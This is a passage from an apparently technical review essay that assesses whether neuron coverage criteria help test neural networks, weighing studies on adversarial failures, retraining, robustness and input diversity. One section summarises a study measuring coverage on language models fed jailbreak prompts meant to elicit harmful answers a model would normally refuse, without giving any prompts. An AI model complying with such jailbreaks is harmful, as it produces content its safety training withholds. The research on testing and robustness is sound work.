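In a separate experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues show how raising coverage can skew predictions. They took 100 MNIST images of each digit and measured each group's coverage at ten thresholds. The 8s usually had among the highest coverage and the 6s among the lowest. An attack can therefore raise coverage by making other digits look like 8s. They then altered a balanced suite of 300 correctly classified digits, 30 of each. Coverage rose by about 40%, and 45% of the network's predictions became 8. (The paper gives the evenness of these predictions as 0.26, which must be a mistake, because the score can't be below about 0.30 with 45% of predictions on one digit.) This is a single suite, but it shows an easy way to raise coverage without testing the network more broadly.

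### A goal that competes with the attack

The added term makes the attack less likely to succeed. Average success fell from 65% with λ at 0 to 53% with λ at 1 and 35% with λ at 100,000. Some of the negative correlations may come from this trade-off, which would make them weak evidence about coverage itself.

Suppose the suites made with λ at 0 have 20% coverage and 65% success, and those made with the largest λ have 30% coverage and 35% success. Across all suites, coverage and success will be negatively correlated. Yet among suites made with the same λ, those with higher coverage might do just as well as the others or better. Comparing suites within each value of λ would have separated the effect of coverage from that of λ, but the published correlations pool suites across all values.

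The trade-off matters to a tester who plans to generate images that raise coverage, and the experiment measures it for one way of raising coverage. But it arises during image generation, so it is irrelevant to a tester who already has two suites and wants to know which is better.

Attack success is also an imperfect measure of fault detection. A suite of 100 images that all fool the network through the same weakness has a success rate of 100%, while a suite of the same size with 40 failures from ten different causes has a rate of only 40%, although a developer could learn more from the second. Success rates therefore can't show whether higher coverage leads to more varied failures, which was Pei and colleagues' argument for using coverage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study, since nobody had sorted the failures by cause.

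Harel-Canada and colleagues anticipated the objection that another method might produce better test suites, so they ran the same analysis on images from two existing tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest. DeepTest alters road images with transformations such as rotation and uses coverage to guide its choices. For DeepXplore, no correlation was strong enough to support any of the three hoped-for benefits. For DeepTest, only the correlation between coverage and evenness at a threshold of 0.5 was strong enough. Many of the images were also useless as tests, because the tools had turned road scenes completely white and kept the original steering angle as the right answer.

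This only partly answers the point about competing goals, because DeepXplore also weighs coverage against another goal. DeepTest doesn't add coverage to an attack, so it is the better check. But the paper reports only that strong positive correlations were almost entirely absent, so the results for DeepTest could still include moderate positive correlations.

Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe their finding as a lack of correlation. They say they don't consider neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the goal of test generation.

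They add an argument that doesn't depend on the experiments. Suppose a driving network has one neuron that detects vehicles and another that detects stop signs. A single image with a car and a stop sign activates both, so a test suite can fully cover the two neurons without including a car without a stop sign, a stop sign without a car, or an empty road. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ patterns of activity, but an attempt to maximise coverage can stop after reaching only the one in which every neuron is active. This problem arises even if each neuron detects one clear feature, which the researchers doubt.

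### Adversarial examples in every region

Earlier studies reported that tests with high coverage found many failures. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation that doesn't involve coverage. They found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural images were very sparse there.

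Even a tiny network of 50 neurons with five sections each has 5⁵⁰ combinations of sections, or about 9 × 10³⁴, and any real collection of images reaches almost none of them. An attack that starts from any natural image and searches for a wrong answer will probably find one nearby. It will also produce activations that no natural image produced, so coverage rises with the number of failures. The search would have found those failures regardless of coverage, though a tester who sees both rise may credit the coverage.

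DeepXplore's results fit this account, since the tool found more disagreements with its coverage term switched off. The ResNet-20 experiment also fits it, since adversarial images raised coverage no more than ordinary ones did. Li and colleagues call their work preliminary, and it covered only two datasets. Others can test their explanation's prediction that, among suites of equal size, those with more adversarial examples won't consistently have higher coverage.

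### Suites of equal size

Chen and colleagues tested this on nine combinations of network and dataset. The networks ranged from LeNet-5 on MNIST to two ImageNet classifiers, and included two driving networks and a spoken-word recogniser. For each attack, they built 500 suites of 1,000 inputs, mixing natural and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They computed the rank correlation between a suite's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs. Suites of 100 and 500 inputs led to the same conclusions.

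The 29 cases consist of four attacks on each image classifier, two on each driving network and one on the speech network. The table shows how many of the published correlations were at least moderate, whether positive or negative.

| Criterion | 0.4 or higher | −0.4 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.5) | 0 of 29 | 2 of 29 |
| Top-3 | 2 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| 1,000-multisection | 1 of 29 | 7 of 29 |
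| Boundary | 3 of 29 | 1 of 29 |
| Strong activation | 5 of 29 | 1 of 29 |
| Surprise (likelihood) | 13 of 29 | 0 of 29 |
| Surprise (distance) | 5 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

Neuron coverage never reached a moderate positive correlation, with a highest value of 0.34. The finer criteria that divide up each neuron's normal range did no better, and some of their correlations were strongly negative. On one driving network, top-3 and multisection coverage fell as the share of adversarial images rose, with correlations of −0.98 and −0.99. In a smaller experiment with 200 suites, sign-sign coverage had a correlation of −0.54. These results are consistent with Li and colleagues' explanation for most of the criteria based on individual neurons.

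Strong activation coverage, which counts neurons that exceed their training maximum, was the best of that group. Its correlations were high on both driving networks, at 0.53 and 0.81, when the attack blocked out parts of the image. On ResNet-20 it reached 0.72 for FGSM but only 0.06 to 0.14 for the other three attacks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that FGSM does not minimize its changes, so its images are further from the originals. That supports the earlier suspicion that strong activation coverage mainly responds to how far an input is from the training data.

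The likelihood version of surprise coverage did much better. Its correlations were at least moderate on five of the nine combinations and above 0.9 on MNIST for every attack, but weak or absent on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The method compares each input with training examples of the class the network predicted, and the researchers argue that it works less well when many of those predictions are wrong. The networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classified only 65% to 71% of the test images correctly. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because surprise coverage also did poorly on VGG-16, which classifies 96% of CIFAR-10 correctly. On that network, many adversarial images had higher surprise than natural ones, but their values were so close together that they fell into only a few intervals.

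The good results also depended on the upper limit for surprise, which nobody knows how to choose. In the main experiment, the limit was the highest surprise of any test input, so it excluded nothing. When the researchers lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation fell from 0.71 to −0.86 for FGSM on ResNet-20 and from 0.91 to 0.08 on MNIST. This is probably because the excluded inputs were mostly adversarial, so suites with more adversarial inputs had fewer inputs left to count.

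Testers are usually interested in failures on ordinary inputs, and the results for these were even weaker. In suites of natural inputs only, 74% of the correlations between coverage and the share of failures were not significant, and none was above 0.20. This is partly due to the design, because large random suites contain similar numbers of failures, which leaves little variation for coverage to predict. VGG-19 fails on 35% of ImageNet images, so most random suites of 1,000 will contain between about 320 and 385 failures. Suites that deliberately favoured common or rare kinds of image would have been a harder and more useful test.

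The experiments with mixed suites have a different weakness. If natural and adversarial images activate different neurons, coverage could be highest in a suite with half of each. A rank correlation only detects relationships that consistently rise or fall, so it could be near zero even if the adversarial images added a lot of coverage. This can't explain the strongly negative correlations, but it might explain some of those near zero.

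### Coverage on language models

Most work on coverage uses image classifiers, but researchers have also tried the criteria on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in alternating attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A neuron has a separate activation for each token, so the tester must choose which activations count toward coverage.

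*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on models with up to 7 billion parameters, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. It averaged each neuron's activations over all the tokens in a text. One experiment started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that the model still classified correctly or 5,000 that it now misclassified. The alterations were small, such as changing "medicine" to "medicwne".

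On average, the texts that caused failures raised coverage by only 0.32 percentage points more than the harmless ones. In the models that write text one token at a time, such as Llama 2, harmless changes raised strong activation coverage by 21.8 points and harmful ones by 22.6. The largest gap was in the same models, where plain neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose by 1.9 points with harmless changes and 4.1 with harmful ones. Most of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage seems to respond to something besides novelty, but the effect is far too small for a tester to use it to judge whether new inputs are causing failures.

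NLC, a newer criterion, can fall as a test suite grows. It adds up how much the neurons in each layer vary, individually and together, so adding inputs close to the average lowers it. In Llama 2, it fell from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177 when the researchers added failing inputs to the suite.

The criteria responded much more clearly to variety. In one test, Ren and colleagues compared a suite of varied texts with two suites made by slightly altering a small subset of them. The varied suite should have the highest coverage, followed by the larger altered suite. The three suites ranked in this order in 44 of 55 cases. (The paper gives the total as 56, but its tables contain 55.) Boundary coverage in Llama 2 was 45% for the varied suite and 26% for an altered suite of the same size. Coverage also distinguished two-class suites from one-class suites in nearly every case.

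Ren and colleagues then used coverage to guide a search for failures. They started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 altered ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. When coverage guided the search, the program kept any altered text that raised coverage and altered it further.

| Guidance | Failures per 10,000 texts |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
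| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Using neuron coverage alone gave a gain of 15 failures, which is well within chance. Testing with all three criteria together found 456 more failures than random changes did, a gain of 29%. This is some of the best evidence for using coverage as a guide. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35 percentage points, but its results give 4.56.

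This result may still not be evidence about coverage. The random method seems to have altered only the original texts, while the guided method could alter a text repeatedly. Repeated changes move a text further from the original, which makes a different answer more likely, and that answer may sometimes be right. The program kept a text if it raised coverage on any chosen criterion, so using all three returned more altered texts to the queue. That alone could explain why the combination did best. A fair comparison would return randomly chosen texts to the queue just as often.

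The guidance also takes time to compute, about 265 seconds for all three criteria on classification tasks and more than two hours on tasks where the model generates text. At its observed rate, the random method would need about 12,900 texts to find 2,045 failures, so a tester might do as well by skipping coverage and generating 2,900 more texts.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, studied a different kind of failure, in which a model gives harmful answers that it would normally refuse to give. A prompt written to cause this is called a jailbreak. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions and replaced 500 of them with rewordings of other questions in the suite, with plainly harmful requests, or with jailbreaks, so all the suites were the same size. The table shows the relative change in neuron coverage.

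| Model | Rewordings, attention layers | Harmful requests, attention layers | Jailbreaks, attention layers | Jailbreaks, feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | −2.2% | −0.2% | +5.0% | −1.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −4.9% | +4.0% | +14.5% | +1.1% |
| Pythia-12B | −5.1% | −1.1% | +18.0% | −1.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | −4.0% | −3.1% | +5.2% | +0.5% |

Coverage in the attention layers fell when rewordings replaced new questions and rose when jailbreaks replaced them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage and top-10 coverage are relatively effective criteria for language models. But in the feed-forward layers, jailbreaks barely changed neuron coverage and lowered it in two of the four models, so a tester who counted only those neurons would reach a different conclusion.

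Even the attention results may have little to do with failure. OPT and Pythia have no safety training, yet the largest rise in coverage was in Pythia. The researchers also measured coverage at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered, so a prompt counted the same whether the model then complied or refused. They suggest that jailbreaks may raise coverage in models without safety training partly because they use unusual templates and instructions. The same explanation could apply to the other two models. Putting harmless questions into the same templates would show whether the rise comes from the attack or only from the unusual wording.

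## Whether retraining on high-coverage tests improves the network

In ordinary code, a test that raises coverage is useful because it runs lines that no earlier test ran, and a programmer can correct any that turn out to be wrong. With a neural network, the developer instead adds the failing inputs, correctly labeled, to the training set and trains the network again. If the analogy holds, this retraining should improve the network, and should improve it more than retraining on altered inputs that don't raise coverage.

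Retraining a network is only loosely analogous to fixing a bug in a program. A programmer changes the faulty line and leaves the rest alone, which usually corrects the output for every input that failed because of that line. Retraining can change every weight. It may correct the network's answers on the added images but not on similar ones, and it may make right answers wrong.

### Growing training sets

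Yan and colleagues tested the analogy in 2020 on eight networks: three for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and three for SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. For each network they generated a large pool of adversarial examples, picked the 250 that raised coverage most, and added them to the training set. They did this ten times, which gave eleven nested training sets, including the original. They then trained a network on each set and attacked the resulting networks.

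They used eleven measures of robustness. These cover how often the attack succeeds, how confident the network is in its wrong answers, how far the attack has to alter the images, and whether the wrong answers persist after blurring and compression.

Coverage rose as the sets grew, but none of the eleven robustness measures improved steadily. All 132 rank correlations between a coverage criterion and a robustness measure lay between −0.4 and 0.4. The correlations with the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from −0.2 to 0.2.

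This is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks. The 2,500 added images made up only 3% to 5% of each training set, so any effect may have been small. The correlations also seem to pool all eight networks. Adding images can't lower coverage, so on a single network no two criteria should be negatively correlated as the set grows. Yet the paper reports a correlation of −0.57 between neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.9 and the likelihood version of surprise coverage. Pooling would explain this, since a small digit classifier and a ResNet start from very different levels of coverage. Such differences could easily hide a relationship within each network.

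A positive result would also have been ambiguous, because coverage and the number of adversarial examples rose together. Any improvement might have come from the extra examples alone.

### What the two kinds of test images look like

Yan and colleagues also compared two ways of generating tests, DeepHunter and PGD. DeepHunter is a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly alters inputs at random, and it keeps the inputs that raise coverage. It changes the brightness, contrast and blur of images, and shifts, rotates and stretches them. PGD follows the gradient and ignores coverage.

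In tests with 1,000 images per method and network, PGD fooled seven of the eight networks at least 99.8% of the time. DeepHunter succeeded 62% to 94% of the time and beat PGD only on VGG-16, where PGD succeeded 89% of the time. When the researchers modified PGD to barely change coverage, it still succeeded almost every time, so a tester can find many failures without raising coverage.

DeepHunter's images were also more visibly distorted. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.96 to 0.99 of the full brightness range on MNIST, compared with 0.3 for PGD, and about 0.7 on the house numbers, compared with 0.031. Yan and colleagues liken such images to program inputs that violate a precondition, such as a negative number given to a function that accepts only positive ones. A program's failure on such an input is weak evidence about its quality.

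But the largest pixel change is a poor measure for this purpose, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. Moving a white digit two pixels to the left turns some black pixels white, a change of nearly 1, and the digit is as easy to read as before. (They say they limited both methods to a fifth of the brightness range, but neither method's MNIST images stay within that limit.)

### Protection against one kind of input

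Next, they retrained each network in two ways, once on coverage-guided images and once on PGD examples, and tested both versions on ordinary, coverage-guided and PGD images. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three networks for MNIST and for the house numbers. It leaves out VGG-16, which fell to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, after retraining on coverage-guided images.

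| Networks | Retrained on | Ordinary images | Coverage-guided images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Coverage-guided | 0.0 | +1.9 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | PGD | −1.6 | +1.6 | +19.7 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Coverage-guided | −16.4 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | PGD | −5.0 | −1.7 | +36.6 |
| House numbers | Coverage-guided | +3.3 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| House numbers | PGD | −5.0 | −4.9 | +47.3 |

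Retraining on coverage-guided images gave essentially no protection against PGD. Yan and colleagues say that PGD training also gave essentially no protection against coverage-guided images. This holds on CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset, but on MNIST, PGD training helped with coverage-guided images about as much as coverage-guided retraining did.

The middle column doesn't show how many of the discovered failures retraining corrected. Before retraining, the networks classified 57% to 90% of these coverage-guided images correctly, although DeepHunter had fooled them most of the time in the earlier comparison, so the two experiments must have used different images. On LeNet-1, for example, the share of wrong answers fell from 12.1% to 9.7%, a modest improvement on altered images in general.

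### The replication

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated these experiments and extended them to a larger network, higher-resolution images and more ways of generating tests. They also changed the retraining to be closer to what developers do. They again found that coverage-guided methods were worse than gradient-based ones both at finding failures and at making networks robust.

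They also confirmed that training on gradient-based examples doesn't correct the failures that coverage-guided testing finds. This training lowered accuracy on ordinary images. The accepted explanation for the uncorrected failures, from Yan and colleagues, was that gradient-based methods can make only differentiable changes to an image, meaning those for which a gradient exists, while coverage-guided methods can make others as well. Yang and colleagues tested this by restricting the coverage-guided method to differentiable changes. Gradient-based training still didn't correct the failures, which contradicts the explanation.

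One possible reason is the size of the changes. Brightening a whole photograph is differentiable, but it changes every pixel's value by much more than PGD's limit allows. A network trained to be robust to tiny changes isn't necessarily robust to a large one.

This result partly supports coverage-guided testing. A network can do well against PGD and still fail on a blurred or rotated image, so developers need to test for both. If PGD training had also corrected the failures DeepHunter found, a developer could have dropped DeepHunter and used only PGD.

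However, the defence applies to the alterations, and a tester can blur and rotate images without measuring coverage. Yang and colleagues compared the altered images that raised coverage with those that left it unchanged and found no significant difference. If coverage made DeepHunter's images valuable, the two groups should have differed.

### Retraining with and without the coverage requirement

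A more direct test is to run the same retraining twice, once with a coverage requirement and once without. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) did this in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* with YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around the people in a photograph. They trained it on 10,000 pictures of crowds and looked for failures in 5,000 others, which they altered either with natural changes, such as changes in brightness, sharpness and scale, or with an attack called Daedalus.

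Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, an altered picture counted as a failure if the network's precision on it fell far enough below its precision on the original. In the second, the altered picture also had to have higher coverage than the original. They tried the second version with neuron, boundary and strong activation coverage.

Retraining on the failures raised precision by an average of 26% to 64% relative to the original network, depending on the type of robustness tested. But requiring higher coverage brought no significant further gain.

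This comparison, which Yan and colleagues' design lacked, is evidence against coverage. Its limitation is that the requirement compared each altered picture only with its own original, so a picture could pass by activating neurons that hundreds of other pictures had already activated. A fuzzer such as DeepHunter keeps an input only if it adds to the coverage of the whole collection. This stricter condition might select more varied failures.

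In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) report the largest gains from retraining. They fuzzed image classifiers for four datasets with realistic changes such as fog, rain and motion blur, using seven coverage criteria and three ways of choosing which image to alter next. They then retrained the networks on some of the resulting failures and tested them on others. Accuracy on these unseen failures rose by 77.5 percentage points on average, while accuracy on the original test images fell by 0.4 points.

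The gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the fuzzer keeps only images that the network gets wrong. Accuracy on such images therefore starts at or near 0%, and any retraining that improves the network's performance in fog will raise it a lot. Still, the retrained networks also handled altered images that weren't in their training data, so they had done more than memorise those examples.

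The choice of criterion had little effect on robustness but a large effect on running time. The fastest criterion, latent space class dispersion, needs little more than the average internal representation of each class and took 128 minutes on average. Neuron coverage took nearly nine times as long, and k-multisection coverage took more than two days. All 84 set-ups used some coverage criterion, so we can't tell from them whether guidance by coverage is better than none. But if seven quite different criteria lead to similar gains, most of the gains probably come from the realistic alterations.

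### Coverage and robustness across many networks

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks with higher coverage are more robust in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (published as *An Empirical Study on Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*). They compared 100 networks for MNIST and CIFAR, using 25 measures of coverage, robustness, attack and defence. High coverage didn't reliably go with high robustness. Retraining on adversarial examples raised coverage but didn't necessarily make the networks more robust.

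They measured robustness with the global Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in the network's output to the change in input that produced it, so a low value means a stable network. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest change to an input that could alter the network's answer, so a high value means a more robust network.

The Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score are both imperfect measures of robustness. Multiplying all the weights and biases of the output layer by 10 makes the Lipschitz constant ten times as large, but it doesn't change which class has the highest output for any image, so the network is no easier to fool. The CLEVER score avoids this problem but is only an estimate from sampled gradients. A weak correlation between coverage and these measures could mean that coverage is uninformative, but it could also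 be partly due to flaws in the measures.

Woo, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *K-SNAC*, followed the same approach with 36 networks and found another reason for weak correlations. Strong activation coverage and boundary coverage had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of test images. They give a simple explanation for strong activation coverage. If the training and test images come from the same source, the highest activation of a neuron is equally likely to occur on any of them, so the chance that it occurs on a test image is

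test images / (training images + test images)

For MNIST this is 10,000 / 70,000, or 14.3%, so the earlier LeNet-5 figures of 13.8% and 14.9% are about what chance would give.

A network's robustness stays much the same however many images a tester uses. Woo and colleagues measured coverage on test sets of 10 or 20 different sizes, which added a lot of variation in coverage with no matching change in robustness. This pulls the correlation between the two towards zero.

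Woo and colleagues' own criterion counts a neuron as covered when its activation exceeds its training average by a chosen number of standard deviations. Coverage under this criterion had correlations of −0.58 to −0.75 with CLEVER scores. Networks with high CLEVER scores are hard to fool, so these correlations link higher coverage to less robust networks, as do the positive correlations with the Lipschitz constant. Woo and colleagues read the CLEVER correlations as a sign that higher coverage means greater robustness, which seems backwards. They haven't yet tested whether using the criterion improves a network.

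### Raising coverage by changing the network

In all these retraining experiments, coverage rises because the developer adds images. Piat, Fadili and Jurie instead kept the images and changed the network in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, which they presented at the IEEE International Conference on Image Processing in October 2023.

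They define a neuron's coverage as

coverage = −D(uniform, activations)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and "uniform" means that the neuron's activations spread evenly over its range. Coverage is 0 for a perfectly even spread and negative otherwise. Unlike the usual count of covered neurons, this quantity has a useful gradient, so training can raise it directly. Piat and colleagues trained networks to minimise

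loss − ν × coverage

with ν set to 100. The table compares the resulting networks with ones trained in the ordinary way and ones trained on PGD examples. It gives accuracy in percent under PGD and under a Carlini-Wagner attack that also tries to raise coverage. The clothing images are from Fashion-MNIST.

| Attack | Dataset | Ordinary training | Coverage training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
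| PGD | House numbers | 24 | 47 | 88 |
| PGD | Clothing | 7 | 18 | 91 |
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 28 | 71 |
| Carlini-Wagner + coverage | House numbers | 71 | 46 | 92 |
| Carlini-Wagner + coverage | Clothing | 59 | 29 | 86 |
| Carlini-Wagner + coverage | CIFAR-10 | 57 | 24 | 78 |

Piat and colleagues found that coverage training roughly doubled accuracy under PGD attacks but made the networks much easier to fool with attacks that include a coverage term. PGD training did much better against both kinds of attack, and adding coverage to adversarial training never improved on adversarial training alone. These results are more mixed than either of the paper's conclusions, which are that coverage and robustness have no clear correlation and that coverage training is slightly better than ordinary training on every measure of robustness.

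Some of the figures for PGD training are probably too high. On images of clothing, networks trained this way correctly classified 86% of the unaltered images but 91% of the attacked ones. An attack can leave an image unchanged, so an effective one can't raise accuracy.

The gain under PGD shows that spreading out activations can help, an effect the researchers compare to regularization, which constrains a network so that it doesn't fit its training data too closely. The gain doesn't support the analogy with bug fixing. The software equivalent of spreading out activations would be rewriting a program so that its existing tests run more of it, which a programmer can do by deleting untested code.

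### Robustness to attack as a measure of quality

Most of these studies evaluate a network by how well it resists deliberate attacks. That is the right test for a spam filter or a malware detector, because people try to fool them. It is less suitable for a driving network, which encounters fog and glare much more often than attacks such as PGD.

The choice of measure can change the result. A limit on how far each pixel may change admits PGD's images but excludes most fog, rain and motion blur, which is why Vekariya and colleagues didn't impose one. The precondition argument therefore depends on what the network is for. For example, a digit rotated by 20 degrees is a normal input for a network that reads handwriting, but tiny pixel changes computed from the network's own gradients will never arise by accident.

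Judging retraining by attacks alone also ignores its effect on ordinary accuracy. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, PGD training made the house-number networks far more robust to PGD but lowered their accuracy on ordinary photographs by 4 to 6 points. Retraining on coverage-guided images raised that accuracy by 2 to 4 points but left accuracy under PGD close to zero. The second outcome is better if nobody is going to attack the network.

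The standard is also stricter than the one programmers apply to code. Fixing a rounding error doesn't protect a program against malicious input, but the test that exposed the error was still useful. It is reasonable to ask only that retraining on blurred images make a network better with blurred images it hasn't seen, and on several of these networks it did. Supporting the claim for coverage also requires showing that retraining works better when the images are selected for coverage. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested natural changes, common image corruptions and an attack, and coverage didn't help with any of them.

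## Whether neuron coverage measures the diversity of inputs

Neuron coverage could be useful even if it doesn't predict how many failures a test suite will find, provided that suites with higher coverage contain more varied inputs. Varied inputs should expose more kinds of mistake, which was part of Pei and colleagues' case for coverage. In their experiment, images of two different digits covered more neurons than two images of the same digit.

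### Three ways for images to differ

Whether a suite is diverse depends on how the tester measures the difference between two images. She can compare:

- their pixels
- their features, meaning the activations they produce in a separate network that somebody trained for general image recognition
- the activations they produce in the network she is testing

These measures can give very different results for an adversarial example and its original. Suppose PGD changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tested network's classification changes from frog to truck. The pixel distance between the two versions is 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.7, whereas two unrelated pictures whose numbers differ by 0.25 on average are at least 13.9 apart. A separate network will often still classify both versions as a frog. But the tested network's activations must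 have changed substantially, at least near the output, because its classification changed. A suite of 50 such pairs therefore contains about 50 different images if we compare pixels, and closer to 100 if we compare the tested network's activations.

Neuron coverage uses only the tested network's activations, so it could track variety in pixels or features only indirectly. It is an incomplete measure even of variety in activations, because one street scene with a car and a stop sign can cover the neurons for both.

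### Measuring diversity without the tested network

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, used features from a separate network, the ImageNet classifier VGG-16, and tried three ways of turning them into a diversity score. A tester can compute the features without running the network under test, which helps if a supplier keeps that network secret.

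Geometric diversity treats each image as an arrow whose coordinates are its features, and measures how much space the arrows span:

geometric diversity = det(V × Vᵀ)

where V has one row of features per image and det is the determinant. With two images and two features, this is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two arrows form. Images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. Replacing the second image with one at (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the first, lowers the score to 0.36. Two identical images score 0, so the tester has to remove duplicates. The suite also can't contain more images than there are features, or the score is always 0.

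The standard-deviation measure computes how much each feature varies across the suite and combines the results into one number. As Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out, it can give a higher score to a suite with two tight groups of images than to one in which every image is different. For example, if a feature has the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 on four images, its standard deviation is 0.5, but if the values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, it is 0.37.

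Normalized compression distance relies on similar files compressing well together. A suite scores high if compressing its images together saves little space.

To check the measures, the researchers took 20 suites of 100 images from a single class, then added one class at a time while keeping each suite at 100 images. Geometric diversity rose with every added class, and the standard deviation mostly rose too. Compression distance barely changed, with averages between 0.9895 and 0.9913, and took about an hour per suite to compute, so they dropped it.

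### Counting faults instead of failures

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had sorted the failures in their experiments by cause. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to do so by grouping similar misclassified images and treating each group as one fault.

They collected the misclassified images from the training and test sets and described each by its VGG-16 features, its correct class and the class the network predicted. They used UMAP to reduce these descriptions to fewer dimensions while keeping similar images close together, then used the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN to find dense groups. Between 3% and 9% of the misclassified test images belonged to no group. This gave between 85 and 187 clusters for each of six combinations of network and dataset.

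If a cluster has a single cause, retraining on part of it should correct the rest. For each of the ten largest clusters on two CIFAR-10 networks, the researchers added 85% of the cluster to the training set, retrained the network, and tested it on the other 15%. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the held-out images, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters.

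This shows that the images within each cluster are related, but not that each cluster has its own cause. Images in a cluster tend to share a correct class and a wrong answer because the clustering used both. Training on many cat images that the network mistook for dogs will make it favour "cat" on similar images, whatever caused the original mistakes. Comparing clusters with the same two classes would have been a stricter test.

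### What went with the number of faults

For each combination of network and dataset, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 unaltered images. They then correlated the suites' diversity and coverage with the number of fault clusters each suite reached, which gave 30 correlations for each measure.

| Measure | Positive and statistically significant |
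|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
| Standard deviation | 10 of 30 |
| 1,000-multisection coverage | 5 of 30 |
| Top-3 coverage | 4 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage (likelihood) | 3 of 30 |
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.1) | 2 of 30 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage (distance) | 0 of 30 |

Of the 210 results for coverage, 18 were positive and significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 5. Coverage may therefore have a weak relationship with faults, but it is too unreliable to guide a tester. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results for ordinary inputs.

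Geometric diversity did much better, though its correlations with faults were modest. They ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 on four of the six combinations, and a correlation of 0.3 means diversity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in faults. Geometric diversity was also three to five times faster to compute than surprise coverage.

There is reason to want a replication before relying on this result, because the 20 correlations on those four combinations vary less than they should by chance. Their standard deviation is 0.04. With 60 suites per correlation, chance alone should make it about 0.12, and the corresponding figures for neuron coverage have a standard deviation of 0.14. Aghababaeyan and colleagues treat the consistency as a strength.

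The results for the smallest suites are also puzzling. One of the CIFAR-10 networks fails on about 17 of every 100 images. If those failures were spread over 187 clusters of similar size, few would share a cluster, so there would be almost as many faults as failures. Yet the researchers report no significant correlation between diversity and the share of failures in preliminary experiments. Clusters of very uneven size might explain the difference.

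The diversity score and the fault clusters both use VGG-16 features, so a suite that spreads widely in that space might reach more fault clusters almost automatically. To rule this out, the researchers also clustered the whole test set, including correctly classified images, and counted how many of those clusters each suite reached. In eight comparisons, this count never had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults, which eases the concern about the shared features. But this count is also a reasonable measure of diversity, so the positive finding applies to geometric diversity in particular, and we can't assume that other measures would do as well.

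### Whether diverse suites have higher coverage

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also correlated geometric diversity with coverage. Of 175 correlations, 13 were significantly positive, 3 were significantly negative, and 159 were not significant. They conclude that coverage and diversity are generally unrelated.

The evidence for this is weaker than the count suggests. Judging from several of the published p-values, the researchers used only about 25 to 45 suites per correlation here, not 60. With 30 suites, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant. Most of these tests would have missed a correlation between diversity and coverage as strong as the one between diversity and faults.

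The suites may also have differed too little in diversity for coverage to reflect it, since random samples of the same size from one test set all contain roughly the same mix of images. Ren and colleagues' suites differed much more, and coverage was usually higher for varied texts than for slightly altered copies of a few texts. The two results are compatible if coverage is lower for highly repetitive suites but doesn't reliably differ among suites that are all fairly varied.

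### NLC

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, tried to design a coverage criterion that does reflect diversity. They argue that neurons in a layer work together, so a criterion shouldn't examine each one separately or reduce its activation to active or inactive. They list eight requirements, including that a criterion should capture how neurons' activations are related and should not require the tester to choose thresholds or other settings. Scores on their criterion, NLC (neural coverage), sometimes fell when Ren and colleagues added failing inputs to a suite.

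NLC starts from the covariance of each pair of neurons in a layer, which is the average of

(activation of neuron i − its mean) × (activation of neuron j − its mean)

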